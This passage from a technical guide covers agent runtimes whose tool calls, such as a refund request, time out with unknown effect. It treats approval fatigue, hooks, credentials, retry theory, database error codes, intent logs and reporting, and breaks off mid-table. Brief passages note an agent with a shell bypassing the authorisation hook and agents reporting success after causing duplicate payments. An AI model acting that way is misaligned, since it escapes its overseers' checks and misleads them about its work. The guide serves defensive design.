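Calls that code cannot judge can be referred to a person, but this works badly if the person has to answer too often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that users were careless.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. While the testers worked on a coding task, the researchers replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also not risking their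 own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. Still, the decline over a session suggests that people may become less careful when a system asks often.

People also switch the requests off. Anthropic reports that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that approved every command for a programming language such as Python. This is almost the same as approving any command, because a Python program can do nearly anything.

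The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented to them, which suggests that people do pay attention to requests that are rare and worth reading. A manager who has to confirm every 40-dollar refund will probably stop reading the requests within a week. The shop would do better to let the policy decide small refunds and send her only the unusual ones, with the customer, the amount and the reason on one screen.

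### Isolation and narrow credentials

A hook can block only calls that go through it. If the refund agent had a shell and could find the payment service's key, it could send a refund request directly, and the runtime would never call the hook for `create_refund`. Ordinary code in the shop's systems that issues refunds without an agent also bypasses the hook.

A container or similar isolation can prevent a script from writing to a folder or connecting to the payment service, even if no rule flagged the script as dangerous. But it cannot distinguish a correct refund from a wrong one, because both look like the same kind of network traffic.

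Narrow credentials limit what a call can do once it reaches the service. If the shop's key can only create refunds, an agent that gets past the hook still can't send money to a new bank account. *AGENTCAP* goes further by putting a gateway in front of the tools to check every call against its token. The gateway checks whether the token has expired or been revoked, how many calls remain, and whether the agent, action and resource match. For the refund agent, the token could name the charge `ch_812` and permit one call. A second refund request would then fail at the gateway even if a bug in the hook had allowed it.

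## Why can a tool call end with nobody knowing whether it took effect?

The payment service makes the refund on its own computers, and the shop's runtime gets the result only from the reply. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the effect channel, through which an action changes the world, from the response channel, through which the agent receives an answer. Most agent software is written as if the response always matches the effect.

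### Where the refund request can fail

Normally the runtime opens a connection to the payment service and sends the request. The service records the refund in its database and replies with the refund's number. A failure can interrupt this at any point:

| Where the failure occurs | What reaches the runtime | Has the refund been made? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the runtime sends the request | "Connection refused" | No |
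| The network loses the request | Timeout | No |
| The request is stuck in a queue | Timeout | Not yet |
| The service fails before recording the refund | HTTP 500, dropped connection or timeout | No |
| The service fails after recording the refund | HTTP 500, dropped connection or timeout | Yes |
| The network loses the reply | Timeout or dropped connection | Yes |

The runtime has only the middle column to go on, and a timeout fits five of the six rows.

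The runtime can't tell from an HTTP 500, a web service's general code for an internal error, whether a call took effect, even though the service has replied, which it hasn't in a timeout. Suppose the service saves a refund and then hits a bug while preparing the reply. Its error handler sends a 500 although the refund will go through. The runtime would have received the same 500 if the bug had struck just before the save and no refund had been made.

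### Errors that prove nothing happened

"Connection refused" means that the runtime could not connect to send the request, so the service cannot have made the refund. A timeout while connecting is equally good evidence, provided that the runtime's network library reports it separately from a timeout while waiting for the reply. If the service replies that it rejected the request because, say, a field was missing, it has normally not started on the refund.

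Newer versions of HTTP, the protocol that carries most such requests, can give a client more proof that a request was not processed. According to *Request Reliability Mechanisms in HTTP/2*, which reproduces part of the HTTP/2 standard, a client using the older HTTP/1.1 cannot tell what kind of error occurred, and the server may already have done some of the work. HTTP/2 numbers the requests on a connection. A server closing the connection can send a GOAWAY message with the highest request number that it might have processed. If that number is 7 and the refund was request 9, the server did not process the refund. A server can also refuse a single request with the code REFUSED_STREAM, which gives the same guarantee.

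However, each of these errors describes only one attempt, and many network libraries retry failed requests automatically. Suppose the first attempt times out after the service has made the refund. The library tries again while the service is restarting, gets "connection refused", and passes only this error to the runtime. The error is accurate about the second attempt, but the first has already refunded the customer. For calls with effects, developers should therefore switch off automatic retries or have the library report every attempt.

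### Li's five hidden states

To study such failures, Li built LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services that keeps a record of every effect. The agent under test cannot read this record. Li distinguishes five states that a request may really be in:

| State | What the service does | Reply in LIMBO | What it would mean for refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Never executes the request | Timeout or HTTP 500 | The customer gets nothing |
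| Committed | Executes it, but no confirmation arrives | Timeout or HTTP 500 | She gets 40 dollars |
| Late | Executes it after the caller has stopped waiting | Timeout | She gets nothing now and 40 dollars later |
| Partial | Executes part of a batch | Timeout | Some customers in the batch get their money |
| Duplicated | Executes it twice | Success | She gets 80 dollars |

When several states could produce the same reply, LIMBO returns exactly the same bytes and advances its simulated clock by the same amount for each, so an agent cannot tell the states apart by an error's wording or how long it took.

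A request may still be waiting in the service's queue after it times out. The late state is easy to overlook because people tend to think a timeout ends the request.

The partial state arises only if a call has several effects, such as one request to refund ten customers. In LIMBO's version, the call executes the first half of the batch and then times out. Real services can be more misleading because they may report success after applying only some of the changes, as Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues point out.

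A request is duplicated when the network or a queue delivers it twice. In a draft on how HTTP software retries requests, Nottingham concludes that no web application can rely on HTTP to prevent this. To save time, some protocols put the beginning of a request in the first packet they send, and the network may replay that packet. In LIMBO, the reply to a duplicated request is an ordinary success message, so the agent has no particular reason to check for a duplicate.

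### The two generals

Computer scientists were discussing this difficulty in the 1970s. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, retell a story they credit to Gray (1978). Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

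General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. Now B does not know whether the confirmation arrived, and A will not attack without it. A would have to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

No number of messages is enough, even if every message arrives. Suppose a plan worked with some number of delivered messages. Whoever sends the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if the last message does not arrive. The plan would therefore work without that message. Repeating the argument removes every message, but with no messages B never learns of the plan.

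In the refund example, the payment service sends the last message, its reply, and receives no confirmation that it arrived. The shop could confirm each reply, but then it would receive no confirmation that its own message arrived.

The shop's problem is easier than the generals' in one respect. The generals must act at the same moment, whereas the shop needs only one refund to take place and can find out about it later. The story shows only that no exchange of messages over an unreliable network can guarantee that both sides are certain at a given moment, which doesn't rule out paying the customer exactly once.

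### At most once and at least once

In the early 1980s, researchers worked out what a caller can expect from a remote procedure call, the kind of call that gRPC carries. Spector (1982), in *Performing Remote Operations Efficiently on a Local Computer Network*, classified such operations by how often they run when something fails:

| Spector's class | No failure | Lost packets | Lost packets and a crash of the service |
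|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| At-least-once | 1 | 1 or more | 0 or more |
| Only-once, type 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Only-once, type 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the "maybe" class, the caller can send a request once and not retry it. In the "at-least-once" class, it resends the request until a reply arrives, so the operation runs again if the network loses only the reply. Both only-once classes need a way to prevent a resent request from running twice, and type 2 also needs storage that survives a crash. Even with type 2, a caller that crashes and has no such storage never gets the result, although the operation has run. In the refund example, the customer would have her money and the restarted runtime would have no record of the refund.

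Spector assumed a local network that never duplicates packets and always delivers a packet eventually if the sender tries enough times. A runtime that stops trying after 25 seconds does not meet the second condition, so the "1" in the column for lost packets is not guaranteed.

*Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) describes a working system at Xerox with a guarantee similar to Spector's type 1. If a call returns, the procedure has run exactly once. If the caller gets an error, the procedure has run once or not at all, and "the user is not told which." Lecture slides from the University of Washington label this guarantee "at-most-once", which is now the usual term.

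Birrell and Nelson's system did this by numbering calls. Each call carried the identity of the calling machine and process, plus a number that rose with every call. The receiving computer stored the last number from each process and discarded any packet whose number was not higher, so the procedure did not run twice if the network software resent a call. But if a model requested the refund again, the new call would get a new number, and the receiving computer would not discard it.

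The Xerox system also had no time limit on calls. The caller sent small probe packets to the other computer, frequently at first and eventually once every five minutes, and kept waiting as long as it got answers. Only a crash or a broken connection therefore left the outcome unknown. In an agent runtime with timeouts, the outcome can also be unknown when a call is merely slow.

Other systems accept repeated execution. Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide* describes remote calls with at-least-once behaviour, for which developers should write procedures that return the same result however often they run. At-least-once execution suits `list_refunds`. With `create_refund`, it could pay the customer's promised refund twice, while at-most-once execution could leave it unpaid.

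### What the runtime can distinguish

Li defines precisely when two states look the same to a caller. Let *s* and *s′* be two of the hidden states and *o* the response that the caller received. The states are observation-equivalent for that response if two conditions hold:

```
1.  P(o | s) = P(o | s′)
2.  Every read made before the request's effect becomes visible
    returns the same result under s and s′.
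```

Under the first condition, the response is equally probable in both states, so receiving it is not evidence for either. Under the second, a lookup does not help until there is something to see. By this definition, the states absent, committed and late are equivalent after a timeout.

The states may not stay indistinguishable for long. A call to `list_refunds` is well worth making, because if the service has made the refund and its list is up to date, that single call rules out the absent state. If the refund is late, however, the list stays empty until the service makes the refund.

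Real services rarely meet the first condition exactly. Suppose the shop finds that the refund had succeeded in 95 of its last 100 timeouts. The next timeout is then good evidence that the customer has been paid. But if the runtime always assumed so, about 5 in 100 customers whose refund calls timed out would wait for money that never came.

Halpern and Moses give a more general account that needs no probabilities. By their definition, a computer in a network *knows* a fact if the fact holds in every situation that the computer cannot distinguish from its actual one. After the timeout, the refund has gone through in some of those situations and not in others, so the runtime does not know whether the customer has been paid.

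An empty read-back does not prove that a request failed. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of how agents handle timeouts, lists three situations that fit a "not found" result. The request may have ended without any effect, it may still be running, or it may have taken effect without yet appearing in the list. Sending an unprotected request again is correct in the first case but creates a duplicate in the other two.

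### Why reading back is not enough

The obvious policy after a timeout is to read back and repeat the refund only if the list does not contain it. Li's Proposition 1 shows that neither this policy nor any cleverer version of it can always work. It uses four quantities:

- *t₀* is the moment of the timeout.
- *T* is the time within which the policy always finishes the task if the request was lost.
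- *δ* (delta) is the time from the timeout until a slow request takes effect.
- *λ* (lambda) is the read lag, the time an effect takes to appear in the list.

Suppose that each execution of the request pays out again and that the service does not accept an idempotency key, an identifier by which it could recognise a repeat. (Stripe does accept such keys, so the example now needs a more basic payment service.) Suppose also that the runtime's policy depends only on what the runtime observes. The proposition then says:

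```
If the policy always completes the task within T when the request was lost,
it always produces a duplicate when the request is slow and δ > T + λ.
```

The proof compares a lost request with a slow one.

1. If the request was lost, only a new request can pay the customer. The policy therefore sends one at some moment *tᵣ*, no later than *t₀ + T*.
2. If the request is slow, no read can show its refund before *t₀ + δ + λ*. Since *δ* is greater than *T + λ*, this is later than *tᵣ*.
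3. Up to *tᵣ*, the runtime has received the same timeout and the same read results in both cases. A policy that depends only on observations must act the same way in both, so it sends a new request in the slow case too.
4. The slow request takes effect at *t₀ + δ*, and the customer gets two refunds.

The argument holds under a weaker condition than the one Li states. Step 2 needs only *δ + λ* to be greater than *T*, because a refund that has gone through but does not yet appear in the list leads to the same mistake by the runtime as one still on its way.

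Choosing at random whether to repeat the request does not help either. A policy that repeats it half the time completes the task in half the cases where the request was lost and, by the same reasoning, pays twice in at least half the cases where the request is slow enough. Repeating less often reduces duplicate payments, but leaves more customers with nothing when requests are lost.

### A refund that arrives after 90 seconds

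Suppose the runtime reads back 30 seconds after the timeout, finds no refund, and sends the request again at 35 seconds. The new request takes one second. The list is always up to date, so *λ* is zero.

| Seconds after the timeout | If the first request was lost | If the first request is slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The runtime stops waiting | The runtime stops waiting |
| 30 | `list_refunds` shows no refund | `list_refunds` shows no refund |
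| 35 | The runtime sends the refund again | The runtime sends the refund again |
| 36 | The customer has 40 dollars | The customer has 40 dollars |
| 90 | Nothing happens | The first request goes through, and she has 80 dollars |

Here *T* is 36 seconds and *δ* is 90, so the condition holds. The runtime checked before repeating the request, the check returned a correct answer, and the second request succeeded. Yet the agent can send its email and the run can end normally almost a minute before the second payment.

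Reading back at 100 seconds would have caught this refund, but not one that takes 200 seconds. A later check would still miss any refund that takes effect after it.

The proposition does not apply to a policy that sometimes gives up. The authorisation hook in the shop's policy would have denied the second request, because the run had already used its one refund. This would have prevented a duplicate refund, but the customer would have received nothing if the first request was lost. The proposition also does not apply if the runtime can ask someone who has more information, such as a payment service engineer who can inspect the service's queues. A shop employee who opens the same list of refunds has no more information than the runtime.

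A service can narrow the gap by listing a refund as "pending" as soon as the request arrives. The read-back at 30 seconds would then show a refund waiting in the service's queue, but not a request delayed before reaching the service.

### How long would the runtime have to wait?

Waiting solves the problem if the runtime has a reliable upper limit on how long a request can remain in flight. Let *Δ* be the longest time after the timeout at which the request can still take effect. The runtime waits until *t₀ + Δ + λ* and then reads back. By then the refund is either visible or will never happen, so an empty list proves that repeating the request is safe.

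The read lag lengthens the wait because many services answer queries from a copy of their data that is slightly out of date. Suppose no request can take effect more than 120 seconds after the timeout, but a new refund takes 60 seconds to appear in the list:

```
earliest safe read-back = 120 + 60 = 180 seconds after the timeout
```

If the runtime reads at 120 seconds, it will miss the refund that went through at 90, which only becomes visible at 150, and will pay it again. Waiting only 60 seconds, to cover the lag alone, would be worse, because the lag starts when the refund goes through, not when the runtime receives the timeout. The email may need a longer wait. In LIMBO, a sent message takes 120 seconds to appear in searches, so with the same 120-second limit the runtime would have to wait four minutes.

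A reliable limit is hard to find. Past response times are not enough, because the rare slow refunds are the ones most likely to time out. The limit must also cover every queue and proxy between the shop and the service. A payment service could provide such a limit by accepting an expiry time with each request and refusing to execute the request after that time. According to Li, few services document any limit, and none of the tools in LIMBO does.

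Without a firm limit, the shop can only guess one, and some requests may take longer than whatever it guesses. One set of LIMBO's tests draws delays between 40 seconds and two hours so that each doubling is equally likely. For example, a delay is as likely to fall between one and two hours as between one and two minutes. The range covers about seven and a half doublings, so even an assumed limit of one hour would be too short for roughly 13% of these delays.

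A run with a 120-second deadline cannot wait 180 seconds for a read-back, let alone an hour. The 3 seconds the shop set aside for a read-back are enough to find a refund whose reply got lost, but not one that is still in a queue. Another program has to check for the queued refund after the run has ended.

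## What should the runtime record and report when an effect is unknown?

The runtime needs a separate status, *unknown*, for calls whose effects are unresolved. A program can look for a queued refund after the run has ended only if the runtime has recorded the refund this way. If the runtime records it as failed, an employee or another program will probably send it again. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, includes five workflows in which nothing blocks a repeated request. In these workflows, a simple retry after a lost acknowledgement duplicated the effect in all 400 trials.

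### Five statuses for a tool call

A runtime can describe the end of a tool call with one of five statuses:

| Status | When the runtime uses it | The 40 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | The service confirmed the effect | Sent |
| Failed without effect | The runtime tried to send the call and has proof that nothing changed | Not sent |
| Denied | The authorisation hook or a person refused the call | Not sent |
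| Cancelled before sending | The run ended before the runtime sent the call | Not sent |
| Unknown | The runtime tried to send the call and has neither confirmation nor proof | Possibly sent, now or later |

"Failed", "denied" and "cancelled before sending" all mean that no money moved, but they lead to different next steps. The shop can resend a failed refund once the payment service is working again. It should not resend a refund that the hook denied. If an employee stopped the refund, the shop should send it only if she changes her mind.

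The function below picks the status. It assumes that the developer has switched off automatic retries, so each call is a single attempt.

```python
PROOF_OF_NO_EFFECT = {"connection_refused", "request_rejected",
                      "refused_stream"}

def status_of(call):
    if call.denied:
        return "denied"
    if not call.sending_began:
        return "cancelled_before_sending"
    if call.confirmed:
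        return "succeeded"
    if call.tool.read_only or call.error in PROOF_OF_NO_EFFECT:
        return "failed_without_effect"
    return "unknown"
```

The list at the top contains only errors that prove the service did nothing. Any other error on a call with effects counts as "unknown", including one the developer has never seen. A `list_refunds` lookup that times out counts as failed without effect, because it changes nothing.

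Jepsen, a tool for testing how databases behave during failures, works the same way. Its tutorial *Writing a client* marks an operation `:ok` if it succeeded, `:fail` if it did not take place and `:info` if the tester is not sure. Any exception becomes `:info` by default. In the tutorial's example, a test tries to change a key that does not exist, and the database returns "Key not found". Nothing can have changed, so the tutorial adds a rule that turns this error into `:fail`. A developer can add other errors to the list in `status_of` once each is proven to mean that the operation did not take place.

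A status of "succeeded" means only that the refund happened at least once, because the network can deliver a request twice. A call that refunds ten customers needs a separate status for each customer.

### Why "timeout" and "cancelled" are not enough

Many runtimes have no status for an unknown effect. Version 0.6.0 of the Go package *agent*, from July 2026, gives each tool call one of four final statuses: success, failed, cancelled or timeout.

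"Cancelled" and "timeout" record why the runtime stopped waiting, but they don't show whether a refund was made. Suppose an employee stops the run. The refund tool can return "cancelled" if it had not yet sent its request, in which case the customer gets nothing, or if the request had already reached the payment service, in which case she may get 40 dollars. Likewise, a tool can return "timeout" when it could not connect to the service, which means no refund took place, or when it connected and got no reply, which leaves the outcome unknown.

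The package also treats an empty status as success, so that older tools keep working. If a refund tool handles a timeout itself and its developer forgot to set a status, the runtime will record a refund that may never have happened. "Unknown" would be a safer default for tools that have effects.

Developers can work around the missing status. Each outcome in the package also has an error code and a free-form data field, and a hook that runs after the tool can replace the outcome and the text that the model reads. The shop could keep the status "timeout" and add the error code `effect_unknown`. But any program that reads only the status would miss the code, so adding a fifth status to the package would be better.

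### How databases report an unknown commit

Databases have the same problem and already report it. A program that changes a database usually groups its changes into a transaction and sends `COMMIT` to make them permanent. If the connection closes before the answer arrives, the program cannot tell whether the changes became permanent. CockroachDB, a database that runs on several computers at once, then returns the message "result is ambiguous" with the code 40003, `statement_completion_unknown`, from SQLSTATE, a set of five-character error codes that many databases share. Cockroach Labs notes that any database can produce such errors, but CockroachDB is somewhat more likely to because the connections between its own computers can also fail.

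PostgreSQL lists a similar code, 08007 (`transaction_resolution_unknown`), among its connection errors. It has a different code, 08001, for a client that could not connect.

FoundationDB, another database, goes further and separates two kinds of unknown result. FoundationDB's *Developer Guide* describes the following errors:

| Error | Did the changes take effect? | Could they still take effect later? |
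|---|---|---|
| `not_committed`, `transaction_too_old` | No | No |
| `commit_unknown_result` | Unknown | No |
| `transaction_timed_out`, `operation_cancelled` | Unknown | Yes, if the client had already sent the commit |

A FoundationDB program gets `commit_unknown_result` if, for instance, it loses its connection while committing. FoundationDB guarantees that by the time the program gets this error, the transaction has either committed or never will, so one up-to-date read is enough to find out which. There is no such guarantee after a timeout or a cancellation, so the transaction may still commit after a read that finds nothing. FoundationDB has an experimental option that prevents `commit_unknown_result`. According to FoundationDB's *Automatic Idempotency*, a timeout leaves the result unknown even with this option, and programs should not retry a transaction that timed out.

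The word "timeout" can even have the opposite meaning in another product. In Couchbase's *Error Handling*, `TransactionExpiredError` means that the database kept retrying until its time ran out and that the transaction definitely did not commit. A separate error, `TransactionCommitAmbiguousError`, covers cases where it is unclear whether the transaction committed. A program that receives only the word "timeout" would need to know which database it came from to interpret it.

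The result a runtime reports should therefore include the status, the cause and whether the call may still take effect. Most payment services give no guarantee like FoundationDB's, so after a timeout the shop's runtime should assume that the refund may still go through.

Sometimes an effect is unknown because the outcome does not exist yet. *FinalityBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle slow payments, gives them a tool that reads the true record of each payment, with no delays or delivery errors. Even this tool returns "unknown" until the payment settles, however often the agent calls it. An unknown result should therefore include the time at which it was correct.

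### Writing the intent before sending

A status held only in memory disappears if the runtime crashes. To survive a crash, the runtime should keep a log on disk or in a database, and write to it before and after every call that can have an effect:

1. It writes an intent, which states the call it is about to send, and waits until the storage confirms the write.
2. It sends the call.
3. It writes the result.

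For the refund, the log entry might look like this just before the runtime sends the request:

```json
{
  "run": "run_58",
  "call": "call_01",
  "tool": "create_refund",
  "arguments": { "charge": "ch_812", "amount": 4000 },
  "intent_at": "14:31:05",
  "result": null
}
```

If the runtime cannot write the intent, it should not send the refund. The extra write takes little time. In FoundationDB, a commit that survives a crash takes about 10 milliseconds on average, while a model usually needs seconds to write one response.

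The same write should save the authorisation hook's refund count. If the count existed only in memory, restarting the runtime would reset it to zero, and the hook would allow the run a second refund.

### What recovery finds after a crash

Suppose the refund run crashes, and a recovery program reads the log. What it finds depends on when the crash happened:

| When the run crashes | What the log contains | The 40 dollars | Status after recovery |
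|---|---|---|---|
| Before it writes the intent | Nothing | Not sent | The call never began |
| After the intent, before it sends the request | Intent | Not sent | Unknown |
| After it sends the request, before the service makes the refund | Intent | Possibly sent later | Unknown |
| After the service makes the refund, before the run writes the result | Intent | Sent | Unknown |
| After it writes the result | Intent and result | Sent | Succeeded |

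An intent without a result therefore means the effect is unknown. This is too cautious if the crash came just before the request was sent, but the recovery program cannot distinguish that case from the next two.

More log entries would not remove the ambiguity, because the log and the payment service are separate systems and the runtime cannot update both in one step. The runtime could write "sending now" before it sends the request, but it could then crash without sending it. If it instead writes "sent" afterwards, a crash between the two steps could leave a sent request with no entry.

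Without the intent, the log would be empty in the first four cases, and the run would look safe to repeat.

An intent without a result may also belong to a call still in progress, so the recovery program must first make sure that the old process has ended. The runtime may also get a reply from the payment service and then fail to save it, for example because the disk is full. Erlang ADK's evaluation service, which runs tests of agents, stops if it cannot save a job's final outcome, according to *Runtime safety and admission control*. The shop's runtime could similarly stop accepting new refunds until its log works again, because each new refund could otherwise add another unknown result.

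*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) proposes keeping the record in a separate program, called the authority, through which agents must submit their effects. Before answering, the authority saves its decision and adds the effect to a list to be carried out. If the agent loses the answer, it submits the same effect again under the same identity. The authority then returns the effect's recorded status (accepted, pending, complete or needing reconciliation) and does not carry it out twice. This keeps an agent crash from creating an unknown result. But the authority still has to contact the payment service, and that reply can also get lost. The paper acknowledges that the part of the authority that contacts an outside service must prevent or resolve duplicates.

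### Engines that resume from a log

Some runtimes automatically continue a crashed job from its log. Temporal, for example, records each workflow's steps in an Event History. After a crash, a worker reruns the workflow's code from the beginning, a process Temporal calls replay. When the code reaches an activity that has already finished, Temporal supplies the recorded result instead of executing the activity again.

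Replay can also stop a restored agent from writing the same transfer again under a new reference number, a problem that Zheng and colleagues found. If the shop runs each request to the model as an activity, Temporal reuses the model's original tool call instead of requesting a new one.

But the history has the same gap as any other log, because an activity enters it only when the activity returns or produces an error, as Temporal's *Activity Definition* explains. If a worker makes the refund and crashes before it reports back, Temporal executes the activity again. Temporal gives duplicate charges as an example of what can result. It guarantees that an activity with retries will be "observed as completed exactly once", but the activity may run several times before that. The history could therefore show one completed refund when the customer received two.

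Limiting the refund to a single attempt prevents this. According to an answer in *Execution Guarantees of Activities*, a thread on Temporal's forum, activities run at least once by default and at most once without retries. If the worker crashes, the workflow gets a timeout whether or not the refund took place. Temporal reports the timeout as a failed activity, so the workflow's code should record the refund's outcome as unknown.

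The forum answer also suggests a way to keep retries. An activity can include information in its heartbeats, and the next attempt can read the last heartbeat. The refund activity could send the heartbeat "about to request the refund", and a later attempt that found this message would not repeat the request. The heartbeat then serves as an intent, but only if Temporal has stored it before the request goes out.

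The size of an activity also affects what Temporal repeats. If one activity made the refund and then sent the email, an error in sending the email would lead Temporal to repeat both. With two separate activities, Temporal repeats only the one that failed.

Akka's agent runtime also resumes from a log. *Durability and failure*, from Akka, states that the runtime must record the outcome of a call that was in progress during a crash. But a runtime that crashed before the reply arrived has no outcome to record and can save only its intent to make the call.

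After a crash, Erlang ADK's evaluation service marks waiting and running jobs as failed instead of resuming them. That works well for agent tests, which a developer can submit again. For refunds, the label "failed" would be misleading, because a run that was in progress may already have paid the customer. The recovery program should check such a run for intents. If there are none, a new run can start from the beginning. If there is an intent without a result, the program should report the refund as unknown. A run that was still waiting has sent nothing, so the shop can start it again.

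### Which steps have to wait?

The confirmation email has to wait, because it would tell the customer that she has her money. Another refund on the same charge also has to wait, even if a different run or a colleague requests it.

Database testers apply a stricter rule. Antithesis' *A distributed systems reliability glossary*, written with Jepsen, calls an error *indefinite* if the operation may have happened or may happen later. After such an error, the process that requested the operation can do nothing more, because a process must do one thing at a time and the old operation might take effect at the same time as a new one. In the log of Jepsen's tutorial, the test therefore continues under a new process number.

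Stopping everything is simple and safe for the refund run, since only the email is left, but it is often too strict for longer tasks. If a run has to notify three customers and the first message may or may not have gone out, the run can still write to the other two. A step should wait if it relies on the unknown effect, reports it to someone or could repeat it.

The model may misjudge which steps these are, so the authorisation hook should hold them back. The shop could add two rules to its policy:

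```python
    if tool == "create_refund" and log.has_unknown_refund(args["charge"]):
        return deny("An earlier refund on this charge is unresolved.")

    if tool == "send_email" and not run.has_succeeded("create_refund"):
        return deny("The payment service has not confirmed the refund.")
```

The refund rule is based on the shared log rather than one run's memory, so it also applies to a run that starts an hour later. As with the refund count, checking the log and writing the new intent should be a single step.

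The email rule also prevents the agent from telling the customer that her refund is on its way. If the shop wants to tell her something, a program can send a fixed text that is true whether or not the refund goes through: "We have requested your refund of 40 dollars. We will write again when the payment service confirms it."

### What to tell the model

The model needs to know that the outcome is unknown and what it must not do. A bare error message such as "Request timed out" may lead it to try again. The runtime could return this result for the refund call:

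```json
{
  "status": "unknown",
  "cause": "no reply within 25 seconds",
  "may_still_take_effect": true,
  "message": "The runtime sent the refund request but got no reply. The customer may have the money now, may get it later, or may never get it. Do not request this refund again. Do not tell her that it succeeded or failed. End the task and list this refund as uncertain."
}
```

The message does not promise that the runtime will check the refund. In Li's tests, such a promise made one strong model less cautious, so he recommends stating the uncertainty without claiming to resolve it. The hook enforces both prohibitions if the model ignores them.

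### What to tell the supervisor

The runtime should give the supervisor a final status for the run and a list of unresolved calls. It can work out the status from its log:

```
if any effect is unknown:                needs review
otherwise, if all required effects
succeeded:                               completed
otherwise:                               incomplete
```

The runtime should not record the run as completed, even if the model has written a closing sentence and every process has ended normally. An employee has no reason to look into a completed run, and another program may close the customer's case. The runtime should not record the run as failed either, because a program that repeats failed runs would send the refund again.

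In LIMBO, the agent ends each task with a report containing a status (completed, partial or failed), a short summary and a list of operations whose outcome is uncertain. This is a good format, but the runtime should fill in the status and the list, since agents often report success after causing a duplicate.

The runtime should save its report and then let the process end normally, because a supervisor with the restart type *transient* would restart a run that crashed. If the process crashes anyway, a recovery program can build the same report from the log.

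The supervisor or the program that requested the run then passes the list to a reconciliation program, which compares the shop's records with the payment service's and closes the cases it can settle.

### What to tell the employee

The employee needs to know what the agent tried to do, what may have happened to the money and what she should do. For the refund, the message could be:

> **We don't know whether the customer got her $40 refund.** The agent requested the refund on charge ch_812 at 14:31 and got no reply from the payment service. The customer may already have the money, may get it later, or may never get it. At 14:32, the payment service showed no refund, but the request may still be in a queue. **Please do not issue the refund again**, either here or on the payment service's website. The agent has not emailed the customer. The reconciliation program will check again at 15:30.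 If it still finds no refund, the payments team will take over the case.

The message mentions the payment service's website because a refund that an employee makes there bypasses the authorisation hook. It gives the time of the last check because the answer may have changed since. It includes a promise of another check only because the shop has a program to carry it out. A shop without one should name the person responsible.

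Shorter messages are easier to read but can lead the employee to do the wrong thing:

| Message | What the employee might do |
|---|---|
| "The refund failed." | Issue it again by hand |
| "The refund timed out. Try again?" | Press the button and pay the customer twice |
| "The refund was cancelled." | Tell the customer that no money is coming |
| "Task completed." | Nothing, even if the customer never gets her money |

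If the payment service confirms the refund but the call to send the email ends without a reply, the message should make clear that the refund went through and only the email is uncertain. A second email would be a nuisance, but a second refund would cost the shop 40 dollars.

### Do unknown results create too much work?

An unknown result leaves a task unfinished, and someone may have to deal with it. If the request was lost, the customer also waits for money that an immediate retry would have sent her. A runtime that reported every small problem as unknown would avoid duplicates but would be of little use. A test that counted only duplicates would give full marks to an agent that never retried, so Liu and colleagues score whether a retry was justified separately from whether the agent recovered.

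The amount of work depends on how many calls end with an unknown effect and how many of those a program can settle. In the example of the shop that makes 100,000 refunds, 100 get no reply within 10 seconds. An employee who spent five minutes on each of these would need a little over eight hours. If 95 of them went through, the reconciliation program would find those 95 in the payment service's list, and the employee would spend 25 minutes on the other five.

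If the payment service could not detect repeats, resending all 100 refunds would give 95 customers an extra 40 dollars each and cost the shop 3,800 dollars. Five customers would get their money sooner. Resending would take no staff time, but the shop would then have to ask the 95 customers to return the money, which is more work than handling the five open cases.

In Li's tests, agents could ask a simulated operator for help when a call went wrong. With their normal settings, they used an average of 0.6 minutes of the operator's time per task. The real burden could be greater because the simulated operator could see whether each failed call had taken effect, whereas a shop employee may have to contact the payment service. The agents also retried in many cases where asking for help would have been safer.

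Not every unknown effect needs a person's attention. FoundationDB advises developers to consider whether they can accept a transaction committing twice. If an agent adds a note to an internal file, a duplicate note may be less trouble than a review, and the developer can let the runtime repeat that call. Some tools let the runtime repeat a call without risking a duplicate, so it can resolve the unknown itself. The developer should make this choice for each tool in advance, not leave it to the model after a timeout.

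People may stop reading these reports if they get too many, just as they approve permission requests out of habit. The shop should let the reconciliation program run first and send the employee only the cases still open afterwards, oldest first. It should also track the total number of unknown refunds, because a rise from 100 to 1,000 may mean that the payment service has become slower or that a new timeout is too short. An engineer can fix either problem faster than employees can work through 1,000 cases.

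## When is it safe to repeat a call?

A runtime can sometimes settle a refund whose outcome is unknown, without a person's help, by sending the request again. This is safe if the payment service will recognise the repeat, or if the first request has had no effect and no longer can. Liu and colleagues made this idea a precise rule, which they use to score agents.

### A rule for retries

Let *a* be the retry that an agent proposes and *o* what the agent has observed. Let *c* be the contract, meaning what the service guarantees about its lookups and about repeated requests. *W(o, c)* is the set of hidden states that fit both. The rule is:

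```
AdmitRetry(a; o, c) =
    ProtectedReplay(a, c)
    or, for every w in W(o, c):  Terminal(w) and EffectFree(w)
```

The first part holds if the retry repeats the same operation with the same arguments, under a key that the service still honours for the original request. Without that protection, every state that fits the evidence must be terminal, meaning that the original request can no longer take effect, and the request must have had no effect so far. If no state fits the evidence, the formula would allow any retry, because a statement about every member of an empty set is true. Liu and colleagues exclude this case. It means that the runtime has misunderstood the service, so the runtime should stop.

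Suppose the refund request times out and `list_refunds` shows nothing. If the list can be out of date, three states fit the evidence. The table shows how much money the customer ends up with in each:

| What the runtime does | The request ended without effect | The request is still in a queue | The refund exists but is not yet listed | Is the retry justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
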